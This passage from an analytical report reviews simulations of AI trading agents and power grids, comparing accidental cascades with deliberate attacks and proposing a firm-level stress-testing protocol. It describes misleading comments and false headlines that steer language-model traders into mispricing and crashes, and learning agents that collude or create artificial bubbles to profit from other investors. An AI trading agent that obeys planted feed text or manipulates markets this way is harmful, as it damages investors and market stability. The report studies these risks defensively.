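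Speed therefore seems likely to help when fast traders have spare money and no rule forcing them to sell, and to do harm when they all face the same limits. Those conditions can change within a day, because a heavily indebted buyer becomes a seller once its losses are large enough. Experiments with learning agents test this more directly. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, found that individually capable language models could still fail to coordinate in simulated bank runs.

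### How market models differ from grid models

Models of market losses and power line outages share much of their mathematics. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) treats fire sales as a branching process, a method also used for line outages. A bank in the model does nothing until its losses exceed its equity and then sells everything, much as a line carries power until its protection system disconnects it. Large cascades become possible when the gain exceeds 1.

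They also found that diversification can help failures spread, up to a point. Banks that each hold very few assets have little in common, so failures stay local. Holding more assets connects the banks and allows failures to spread, until each bank is so diversified that it can survive a fall in any few of its assets. Near that upper limit, large cascades are rare but bring down almost the whole system. As with a grid near its critical point, a long calm period is a poor guide to how bad the next failure could be.

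However, the loop gain can rise during a grid cascade and fall during a market one. In the outage records from a North American utility, each stage of a long cascade was more likely than the one before to lead to another. In the fire-sale example, the gain falls as the funds run out of assets to sell. A market behaves more like the grid if buyers disappear faster than the sellers' holdings shrink.

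A deeper difference from power grids is that banks act on beliefs about each other, so a bank may run because it expects other banks to. When traders rely heavily on the same public information, Danielsson and Uthemann's model can have two outcomes for the same market, one calm and one a run, and data on debts and holdings can't show which will happen. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues deliberately leave out these expectations because they argue that banks in a fast crisis have no time to adjust before they fail. This assumption is reasonable for some banks, but it excludes the early selling that AI agents might do best. Market models can also become outdated when people use them, because traders who learn of a profitable pattern will trade on it until it disappears.

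An exchange can stop trading and start again with the market intact, as one did for five seconds in 2010, whereas a grid operator who stops the flow of power causes a blackout. A market model should therefore include trading halts and let traders anticipate them, since a trader who expects a halt may rush to sell before it begins. It should also include other markets, because a fund that can't sell its shares during a halt may have to sell bonds to meet a margin call.

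## Testing AI trading agents in simulated markets

In most market models, the modeller specifies how each trader behaves. Researchers have recently replaced these traders with learning agents and language models to observe behaviour instead of assuming it. The results look contradictory. AI traders herded less than finance professionals in one experiment and brought prices closer to their true value in another, but they also emptied a sound investment fund and nearly doubled the depth of a simulated crash.

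### Runs on a healthy fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied investors who can take their money out of a mutual fund early. The fund has 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that each choose whether to redeem (withdraw) or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption leaves less for the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets:

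2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.6, staying in the fund pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should always redeem when θ is below 0.5 and always stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice is to do what the others do, as in a bank run.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent. The Q-learning agents used a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of how well each action had worked in each situation, and usually picked the one that had worked better. They trained over 500,000 repetitions of the game. The LLM investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, which were given a description of the game and chose their actions without any practice.

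| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| All investors know θ | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may default | Still redeem together well above 0.77 | Almost no change |
| Each investor has a private, imprecise estimate of θ | Redeem more often than theory predicts | Close to what theory predicts |

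In the version with default, θ is the probability that the fund pays out, and investors who stay get nothing if it doesn't. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave the same way. The Q-learning agents changed their behaviour because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A cat that has been burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too, so it never learns that they are safe.

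The agents' learning rule shows how this happens. After each round, an agent updates its estimate of the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 1.6 on average and redeeming always pays 1. Each default multiplies the agent's estimate for staying by 0.9, so five in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent starts to redeem. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but half a million repetitions give such a run many chances to occur. The agent then rarely stays, so it collects little evidence to correct the estimate, and the training schedule makes it experiment less over time. Its withdrawal also lowers the payoff from staying for everyone else. Once the other 29 investors redeem, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to push the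 estimate below 1.

Slower learning delayed this collapse but did not remove its cause. Milder defaults helped more. When investors who stayed got back 0.75 in a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the agents stopped redeeming at levels of θ where staying was clearly better. An assessor should therefore ask how often an agent incurred large losses in training, and whether it kept trying the action that led to them.

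The LLM agents had a different weakness: in the middle range they disagreed, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The researchers used another language model to sort the agents' written reasoning. Some agents expected the rest to stay, some treated the outcome as a coin toss, and some prepared for the worst. Private estimates of θ gave them a common way to reason, because each agent then expected the others to redeem below some cut-off. Fewer agents redeemed when the prompt described the same game without mentioning a fund. These results come from one model and three repetitions, so they are weak evidence about language models in general.

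### Less herding than professionals

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models a trading task that 32 finance professionals in London had done in a 2009 laboratory experiment. Each trader can buy or sell an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100, or do nothing. Before deciding, the trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd if they ignore their own hint and follow the majority.

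| How the price responds to earlier trades | LLM decisions that followed the private hint | Professionals' decisions that did |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 61% | 46% |
| Slowly | 97% | 51% |

Traders should always follow their own hint when the price responds fully to earlier trades, because the price then already reflects everything those trades reveal. Copying the majority is sometimes more profitable when the price responds slowly.

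The LLMs avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from the hint alone. One agent with a bad hint calculated that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30, so it bought at 15.52. It overlooked four sales in a row, which suggested that the asset was probably worthless. A market full of such agents would have fewer bubbles, but its prices would be slower to reflect what traders know.

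Telling the LLMs in this experiment to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits changed their behaviour little. They herded in 47% of decisions only after the prompt told them when herding was the best choice, which Hansen and Lee knew from theory. Summaries of the experiment sometimes leave this out and report that LLMs herd when told to maximise profit. With the added instructions, average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. No trading firm has such a theory for a real market, but a firm might train its agents to follow the crowd in the hope of similar gains, and training on profits could teach them to do so without any instruction.

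When red stood for good news and green for bad, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

### How much diversification can achieve

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how much different models' behaviour overlaps. They split each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder, r. Independent remainders average close to zero because some agents buy too much while others buy too little, whereas correlated remainders mean that agents tend to err in the same direction.

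Suppose each of N agents has a remainder with variance σ², and any two remainders have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var(r̄) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As agents join the market, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks, but the total can't fall below ρσ², which doesn't depend on N.

To estimate these quantities, the researchers gave seven language models 64 scenarios that differed in mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48.

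| Number of agents | Variance of the average | Variance if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

With these values, even an unlimited number of agents diversifies only about as well as two independent ones (0.021 divided by 0.010).

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. A regression on capability and shared provider explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the capability score. Having the same provider made no significant difference. A market in which firms buy models from several suppliers may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

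These numbers are rough. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces random variation and probably makes the models look more alike than single decisions would. The remainder also isn't always a mistake, since two models that both react sensibly to an analyst's view will have correlated remainders.

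Risk depends on the floor, ρσ², so the title's claim that better models can create riskier systems requires evidence that the floor rises with capability. Ross and colleagues estimated one floor for the group and did not show this. They acknowledge that a better model might have a higher ρ but a lower σ². If ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.006.

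### When agreement helps and when it hurts

The same researchers then tested language models in a simulated market with a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The models saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value and traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The gap between price and true value shrank steadily as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. Agreement among the models helped keep the price accurate in this market because the value they agreed on was roughly correct.

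Next, every agent read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. Pricing now got worse as language models replaced noise traders. When no noise traders were left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

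The comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly tests whether models obey text in their news feed. The result also differs from a cascade, because agents that believed the comments would value a £100 asset at roughly £70–80, and a market of such agents would tend to settle near that price instead of falling without limit. The experiment is strong evidence that a shared source can mislead a whole group of agents, but it provides little evidence about whether one agent's selling makes the next one sell.

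### Selling because the price has fallen

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested that feedback more directly by recording how three language models managed a holding of 300 shares in situations such as a 6% fall in five minutes. Without any news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. If the holding was already losing money, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold after large falls, doing so in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

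The researchers then built a market of simple agents that followed these recorded decisions. Each agent decided once every four minutes, which is about how long a popular open-source trading agent took in their measurements. Value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and each sale moved the price further when the market was volatile. Apart from tests of deliberate deception, the researchers ran two shocks in which an ordinary seller sold a large block of shares:

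| 400 agents that follow | Largest fall after a small sale | Largest fall after a 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| An equal mix of the three | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them, just over half the 220,000 in the larger sale. In a calm market, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The DeepSeek agents caused a larger fall because they sold while the price was already falling and each sale moved it further. When the researchers kept the price impact constant, the price fell 13.4% instead of 17.3%.

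Timing mattered even more. The fall reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, but was 13.3% when each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes. A simulated version of the US rule that pauses trading in a stock after a sharp move reduced the fall only to 12.9%. These results support Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about speed, at least for agents that sell when they are losing money. The choice of AI model also mattered, since Luna's agents deepened neither fall.

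The small sale became dangerous only in a thin market. Doubling the demand from value traders limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 2.2%. The recorded decisions are another weak point, because each combination of price change, headline and position has only nine answers. Resampling those answers gave a range of 15.8–18.1% for the larger crash, so sampling error alone does not explain the result. Wang and Saxena also replaced the recorded answers with live calls to a model, and the results matched, but that check used Luna and tested a fake headline instead of a fall in price.

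### Learned collusion and manipulation

Agents can also make a market fragile by learning to cooperate. To see what they stand to gain, suppose two speculators know that a share trading at £100 is worth £110. Each share either of them buys raises the price by 1p and, for simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
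|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 333 | £106.66 | about £1,110 | about £1,110 |
| 250 | 250 | £105.00 | £1,250 | £1,250 |
| 375 | 250 | £106.25 | about £1,410 | about £940 |

Two trading agents earn more if both limit their buying, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders would usually need an agreement to resist this temptation.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that Q-learning speculators could sustain such profits without agreement, communication or intent. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that they did so in two ways, depending on how much random trading the market contained. When there was little random trading, the agents learned that unusually aggressive trading pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others trade aggressively too and everyone earns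 less. When there was a lot, they abandoned aggressive trading after some bad luck. At intermediate levels, collusion largely disappeared.

Giving up on aggressive trading after bad luck closely resembles the hot stove effect, but here it raises the agents' profits. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter account of the fund experiment, notes that colluding agents all gain, while agents that rush out of a sound fund all lose. The same learning bias can therefore make agents look clever or foolish, depending on which action it discourages.

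Collusion can make a crash worse. The colluding agents left the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the fire-sale formula from the previous section, lower liquidity raises k, the amount by which each sale moves the price, and so raises the loop gain. A test that looked only for sudden price movements would miss this increase.

In more recent work, the same three economists gave the agents the ability to plan. In a made-up example of the pattern Goldstein describes, good news raises a share's value from £100 to £105. Planning agents buy until the price reaches £108, and trend-following investors then push it to £115. The agents sell to them on the way up, and the price falls back to £105. According to the abstract published in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the agents discovered such strategies on their own when there was enough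 trend-following, and they could create artificial slumps as well as bubbles.

This is the clearest case so far of learning itself causing market instability, because nobody programmed the strategy into the agents. It may matter less in practice, because real trend followers who kept losing money this way would change their strategy or run out of funds. The pattern might therefore last longer in a simulation than in a market.

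### Why the experiments disagree

The agents' information about value explains much of the difference between the two language-model markets. Ross and colleagues' agents saw an estimate of the asset's true value, so a lower price looked like a bargain. Wang and Saxena's agents saw the price, its recent change and their own losses, but no estimate of value, so they could take a lower price as a warning. The same model might therefore calm one market and destabilise the other. In a real crisis, estimates of value become less certain, which brings agents closer to the more dangerous situation of trading without one when the market is weakest.

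Private information has a similar effect. Hansen and Lee's agents each relied heavily on a separate hint, which kept their decisions from converging, whereas the agents that read the same misleading comments had a common reason to be wrong. Private estimates also brought the LLM investors in the fund game closer to the theoretical prediction, although they made the investors' reasoning more alike. Because these investors reasoned in a similar way from different information, their decisions were spread out but predictable.

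The way an agent learns matters most when losses are rare and large. Q-learning agents respond to the payoffs they happened to receive, whereas the LLMs in the fund game calculated an average from the description. The LLMs' advantage may not last in practice, because the prompt told them the exact probability of default, which no real investor knows. A firm that trains a language model on trading profits would also bring back some of the problems of learning from experience.

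### What carries over to real markets

Goldstein argues that simulations predict the real behaviour of AI agents better than laboratory tests predict that of people, because an algorithm can't detect that it is in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a Q-learning table, although the real market will still differ from the simulated one, but it is less convincing for language models. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a fake news report from 2013 that had briefly moved real markets. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the report as a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. A test that replays a famous crash may therefore measure a model's recall of that crash instead of how it would handle a new one.

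The simulated markets are also very simple. Each has one asset or one fund, so losses can't spread to other markets. None of the experiments included margin calls, which are one source of forced selling. Ross and colleagues' price rule divides net orders by the number of traders, so the market becomes deeper as more traders join. This makes the rule unsuitable for finding how many agents a market can absorb.

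Rare crashes are easy to miss when a simulation is run only a few times. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three or five random seeds (starting points for the simulation's random numbers). If a set-up crashes in 2% of runs, five runs have a 90% chance of showing no crash, and even the 50 runs that Wang and Saxena used have a 36% chance. Small samples are enough to detect a large change in average pricing error, but not to estimate the risk of a rare crash.

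Most of the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and it isn't clear which way newer ones would change the results. The colour test suggests that some mistakes disappear as models improve, while the correlation results suggest that the remaining mistakes could become more alike. Training time also limits the Q-learning results. At one decision per trading day, 500,000 repetitions would take about 2,000 years, so a firm would have to train such an agent on fast trading or in a simulator, where it would also learn the simulator's flaws.

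The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. It is meant to show how the LLMs interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The comparison can isolate what the language model adds. In its update of 4 June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

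For now, the experiments are more useful for finding mechanisms than for predicting how often crashes will happen. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, calls correlated exits and the rapid unwinding of crowded positions "mechanistically plausible". Wang and Saxena go a little further by showing that the recorded decisions of one current model are enough to deepen a crash under stated conditions. Whether real markets meet those conditions depends on how many agents hold the same shares, how they time their trades and how many buyers remain, none of which can yet be determined from public data.

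### A protocol for testing effects on the whole market

A firm usually tests whether an agent makes money and stays within its limits. The following steps add a test of what happens when many copies trade at once:

1. Test the complete agent, with its real prompt, data feeds, limits and order-sending software. Record the versions of all of them.
2. Map its decisions before simulating a market. Vary the recent price change, the loss on its holding, the news and the estimate of value, and ask for each decision many times. Use invented companies and dates so that the agent can't rely on memory.
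3. Build a market with at least two assets, borrowed money, margin calls and trading halts. Set the price impact from stressed days as well as calm ones, and check that the market behaves realistically before adding the agent.
4. Lower the price by 1% and measure how much further the agents' own trades lower it. A further fall of 0.4% means a loop gain of 0.4. Add agents until the gain reaches 1, and compare that number with how many the market is likely to have.
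5. Repeat the test with true bad news, a large outside sale and an error in shared data. Run the same shocks and random seeds with no agents and with a simple fixed rule, so that the difference shows what the agent adds.
6. Vary the share of agents with the same model, prompt, data and decision times. Include other firms' agents where possible, and estimate ρ from the decisions instead of counting suppliers.
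7. For agents that keep learning, continue until their behaviour settles, and then run them for longer. Check for lower liquidity and unusually high shared profits as well as crashes.
8. Run each important condition at least 300 times. If none of 300 independent runs crashes, the true crash rate in that simulation is probably below 1%. Report the worst falls and the time to recovery as well as the averages.

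The firm should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. For example, it could set a limit of one percentage point on how much the agents add to the fall in the worst 1% of runs. Running a language model separately for every agent could make 300 runs too expensive, so a firm can use recorded decisions for most runs and live calls for a sample. The sample should include runs in which prices fall, because the agents' own sales can create market conditions that the recorded decisions don't cover. The firm should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or data source changes, because any of these changes can affect how the agent reacts to a loss.

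## Comparing accidents with deliberate attacks

A grid operator or an exchange usually has one budget for preventing failures, so an assessor has to compare accidents and attacks on the same scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes two standard tools that help. A fault tree traces an unwanted failure back to combinations of causes, and an event tree traces the possible outcomes of one initial event.

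### One risk assessment for both causes

Suppose a regional blackout happens only when a large trigger hits an already fragile grid, and the grid is fragile in 10% of hours. (All the figures here are invented.) Accidental triggers of that size occur once every two years, so they cause a blackout about once in 20 years. A capable attacker strikes once every ten years and, if the timing is random, causes a blackout about once in 100 years.

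| Cause | Blackouts | Loss from each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Once in 20 years | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Attack at a random moment | Once in 100 years | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Attack by someone who waits for a fragile hour | Once in 10 years | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If attackers strike at random, accidents matter two and a half times as much as attacks. If attackers can tell when the grid is fragile and are willing to wait, attacks matter four times as much as accidents, even though the attackers are no more numerous or skilled.

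The best defence also changes. Halving the share of fragile hours to 5% would reduce losses from accidents by $125 million a year and losses from randomly timed attacks by $50 million. Assessing accidents alone would miss the $50 million. But a patient attacker would wait longer, so the $1 billion loss would hardly change until fragile hours became very rare or hard to recognise.

### How accidents and attacks differ

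| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Past frequency of similar failures | Who wants to cause harm and who is able to |
| Time and place | Mostly chance | The attacker can choose |
| Several failures at once | Rare, unless the parts share a weakness | The attacker can arrange them |
| Warning | Near misses and small failures | Preparations that the attacker tries to hide |
| Recovery | The trigger has usually passed | The attacker may still have access |

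The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to the risk of future ones. If a country has had no successful attack on its grid in 30 years, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten years, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. If each attack caused $10 billion in losses, the expected loss could be anything from zero to $1 billion a year. That range assumes that attackers' abilities stay the same, but they are changing. Advanced AI models reduce the time that firms have to fix software flaws before someone exploits them, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, a July 2026 report from the ESRB, the EU body that monitors systemic risk.

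There is also little data on accidents involving AI agents, because few agents have controlled anything important for long. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests estimating harm from comparable past events, simulations or structured expert judgement. An assessor could do this for both accidents and attacks, and give ranges instead of single figures.

Timing matters in markets as well. Danielsson calls an attack that lands during a financial crisis a "double coincidence". On a calm day, a failed payment looks like a computer problem, but in a crisis other banks may take it as a sign that the sender has run out of money. An attacker can wait until public data show that the market is under stress, or create the stress first, for example with a false report about a bank. Danielsson also warns that each attack a market absorbs makes attacks of that size look manageable,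 even though the next one may come when the market is under much more stress.

The clearest technical difference between accidents and attacks is how likely they are to cause simultaneous failures. If two lines are each out of service 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are out at once for about 53 minutes a year. The N-1 criterion therefore protects well against independent accidents. It protects much less against an attacker who can disable both lines together, or a shared fault that disables both by accident.

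Warning signs are less reliable than the table suggests. Knight Capital's staff missed the warning signs they had, and the shared shut-off setting in German solar inverters produced almost none.

### Random and targeted damage in networks

In their 2000 paper *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared random failures with targeted attacks in two kinds of network. In an exponential network, most nodes have about the same number of links. In a scale-free network, most nodes have only a few links, and a few hubs have very many. Each simulated network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

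| Network | Nodes removed | Random removal | Most connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | 5% | Path length unchanged | Path length doubles |
| Map of the internet | 2.5% | Path length unchanged | Path length more than triples |

Random removal and targeted attack had similar effects on the exponential network. Paths grew steadily longer, and the network fell apart once it had lost about 28% of its nodes. In a targeted attack, the scale-free network fell apart after losing 18% of its nodes, and the internet map after losing only 3%. When the researchers removed nodes at random, both shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off.

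Random failures and deliberate attacks have different effects because of hubs, the most connected nodes in a network. In a scale-free example with 130 nodes, the five most connected nodes had direct links to more than 60% of the network. A random failure has a 4% chance of hitting one of those five, while an attacker who knows the network's layout can always hit one.

The simulation behind these results models only connections, not loads, so one node's failure never causes another. Targeted removal still seems to be more harmful than random removal in grids, because it did far more damage in Hines and colleagues' power-flow model, although the critical nodes there were those carrying the most power.

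In finance, a shared supplier can be a hub. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models an intruder compromising an AI supplier in an artificial banking system with 60 suppliers, 220 banks and about 2,500 service relationships between them, so the average supplier serves about 42 banks. The simulated losses were heavy-tailed and depended sharply on how quickly the flaw was fixed. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, and the network is synthetic, so the model is better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of real losses.

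### How heavy tails and adaptive attackers change the ranking

The ranking in the first example depends on the assumed loss of $10 billion per attack. Suppose instead that nine attacks in ten cost $10 billion and the tenth costs $300 billion. The average loss rises to $39 billion, and even randomly timed attacks then cost $390 million a year, more than accidents. A $300 billion attack would happen once in 1,000 years, so no record could confirm or rule out that figure.

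Accidents have heavy tails too. Suppose every accidental blackout costs at least $1 billion and doubling the loss halves its likelihood, roughly the pattern in North American blackout sizes. The average then depends on the largest loss that is possible:

mean loss = ln(U) / (1 − 1/U)

Here U is the largest possible loss, in billions of dollars. If U is 100, the mean loss per accident is $4.7 billion, close to the $5 billion in the example. If U is 1,000, the mean is $6.9 billion, and the expected annual loss rises from about $230 million to about $350 million. Past accidents would rarely be enough to determine which maximum is right. Even if losses of up to $1,000 billion are possible, there is an 83% chance that none of 20 accidents, or 400 years' worth, would exceed $100 billion. It is therefore better to report the expected loss together with the assumed maximum, and to show separately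 how likely the very largest losses are.

An adversary who adapts to defences causes a different problem. Suppose a grid has two weak substations. An accident is equally likely to start at either one and costs $5 billion, while an attack costs $10 billion at substation A and $9 billion at B. Fully protecting A halves the expected loss from accidents, from $250 million a year to $125 million. The attacker, who would otherwise have chosen A, moves to B, so the expected loss from attacks falls only from $100 million a year to $90 million. An assessor who treats attacks as another kind of accident would miss this move and credit the protection with preventing the full $100 million.

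Real attackers don't adapt perfectly, and some will give up if the next target is much harder. Still, defences that protect many sites, or limit the damage wherever it starts, keep more of their value against an attacker than defences at one site do.

### The Ukraine attack and large accidental blackouts

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely disconnected substations at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The resulting blackout was the first publicly confirmed to have been caused by a cyberattack. US government investigators reported that it affected about 225,000 customers.

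| Event | Cause | Affected | Longest interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Accident | About 50 million people | About four days in some places |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Attack | About 225,000 customers | About six hours |
| Britain, August 2019 | Accident | About 1.1 million customers | Under an hour |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Accident | More than 50 million people | About 16 hours |

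A customer is a household or business with its own account, so more people than customers were affected in Ukraine. Even assuming three people per account, the 2003 blackout affected about 75 times as many people.

Accidents have caused the larger blackouts so far, but this is weak evidence about how bad an attack could be. The table compares one attack, in Ukraine in 2015, with accidents that are well known because they were large. The attack also didn't cascade. The intruders disconnected customers directly on local networks, and Ukraine's main transmission grid stayed up. The 2015 case therefore can't show whether an attack designed to start a cascade would work.

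Staff restored power within hours by travelling to substations and operating the equipment by hand, but the distributors' control systems were still not working normally two months later. Restoring power by hand would have been harder for a utility that had cut its field staff because software normally does the switching. Such cuts would also slow recovery from an accident in which the control software failed.

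### The dispute over hijacked household devices

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, argued that someone who controlled enough internet-connected air conditioners and heaters could disrupt a power grid by suddenly changing demand. Their simulations produced local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. A 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a model of the western US grid. In a model of the Polish grid, a 1% rise led to 263 line failures that affected 86% of demand.

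In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied that these simulations left out much of a real grid's protection. The western US model had only nine nodes and no automatic disconnection of customers at low frequency, which would normally act before the generators shut down. The Polish simulation appeared to disconnect lines as soon as they were overloaded, whereas real relays wait, and wait longer for smaller overloads. Because the two simulations used different grids, neither showed how frequency and line flows affect each other.

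Huang and colleagues put these protections into a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Repeating the earlier attacks caused no blackout. Stronger attacks, in which the attacker controlled more than 8 million air conditioners, split the grid into three or more islands and made protection systems disconnect some customers, but the grid as a whole kept running. Each island would be more vulnerable to the next fault.

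The 2019 results are a good answer to the 2018 figures, but they assume an attacker who knows little about the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, argue that an informed attacker who picks the time and place could do more than those results suggest. Cardenas co-wrote both papers, so the difference seems to reflect a change in the assumed attacker more than a split between opposing camps. The dispute is about how much an attacker could learn about the state of a grid, which simulations can't settle.

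*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) uses a model published by Britain's grid operator to look for the smallest sudden rise in demand that would push frequency down to 48.8 hertz. At that frequency, automatic equipment disconnects 5% of demand.

| Fast-responding batteries | Sudden rise that triggers disconnection |
|---|---|
| None | 1,027 MW |
| 400 MW | 1,431 MW |
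| 500 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 600 MW | 1,633 MW |

Each extra megawatt of battery response raised the threshold by about one megawatt. The model is based on the 2013 grid, so its exact figures may not apply today, but their scale is realistic. In the accidental British blackout of August 2019, the grid lost about 1,900 megawatts of supply after a lightning strike, and frequency fell to 48.8 hertz.

This test is useful to an assessor mainly because intent does not change the physics. About 150,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each would reach the 1,027-megawatt threshold, whether an intruder switched them on or their own software did so when a cheap tariff began. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest that such thresholds could help the UK decide which companies that control large loads need cyber-security rules. The same companies would be a sensible starting point for rules against accidental switching.

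### Studies of misled trading agents

The same difference between random and one-sided disturbances applies to trading agents. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a group of language-model agents false social-media posts about Apple shares. Three agents analysed posts, news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their views into a trading decision. In one test each false post was randomly positive or negative, and in another they were all negative. They also tested a single agent and a team with two coordinators.

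| False posts, as a share of those read | Random, one coordinator | Negative, one coordinator | Negative, two coordinators | Negative, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +2.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −5.2 |
| 30% | +0.9 | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| 75% | +1.7 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the month's return. Random posts did no lasting harm because they largely cancelled out, as independent errors do. Negative posts all pushed in one direction. The teams did better than the single agent because the analysts who read news and accounts partly offset the one who read the posts.

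The test covered only Apple shares in November 2021 and used an older model, GPT-4o mini. The share price rose about 10% that month, so an agent that turned pessimistic was likely to earn a lower return. If the price had fallen, the same posts might have raised the agent's return. The agents' trades did not affect the historical prices, so the experiment measures harm to one investor and not to the market.

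Wang and Saxena did measure the effect on a market, using the same simulated agents that deepened a crash by selling as prices fell. This time the trigger was one false headline claiming that the company was under investigation. The headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the price fell by about 9.6%, whichever of the three language models the agents followed. When the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell by 5% or more in only 2% of runs with 100 agents, but in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300.

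GPT-5.6 Luna never sold because of a falling price, so its agents added nothing to the accidental crashes. But it sold after 77% of the false headlines, and its agents then crashed the market about as badly as the others did. A firm that tested Luna only for accidents would have called it safe. Requiring agents to confirm a headline with a second source before acting on it prevented the false headline from having any effect beyond the original 0.1%, but left the crashes that began with ordinary selling exactly as deep as before.

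Wang and Saxena also replayed a false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. All three language models sold their whole holding every time. The original release also fooled human and conventional traders, so language models did not introduce this weakness. They could, however, make traders' reactions more uniform, and the market falls furthest when hundreds of accounts sell within the same few minutes.

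The misleading comments in Ross and colleagues' simulated market also pushed every agent in the same direction. These experiments suggest that counting the agents that rely on one source would measure the damage from either a deliberate falsehood or a data supplier's mistake.

### Attacks on weaknesses that optimisers created

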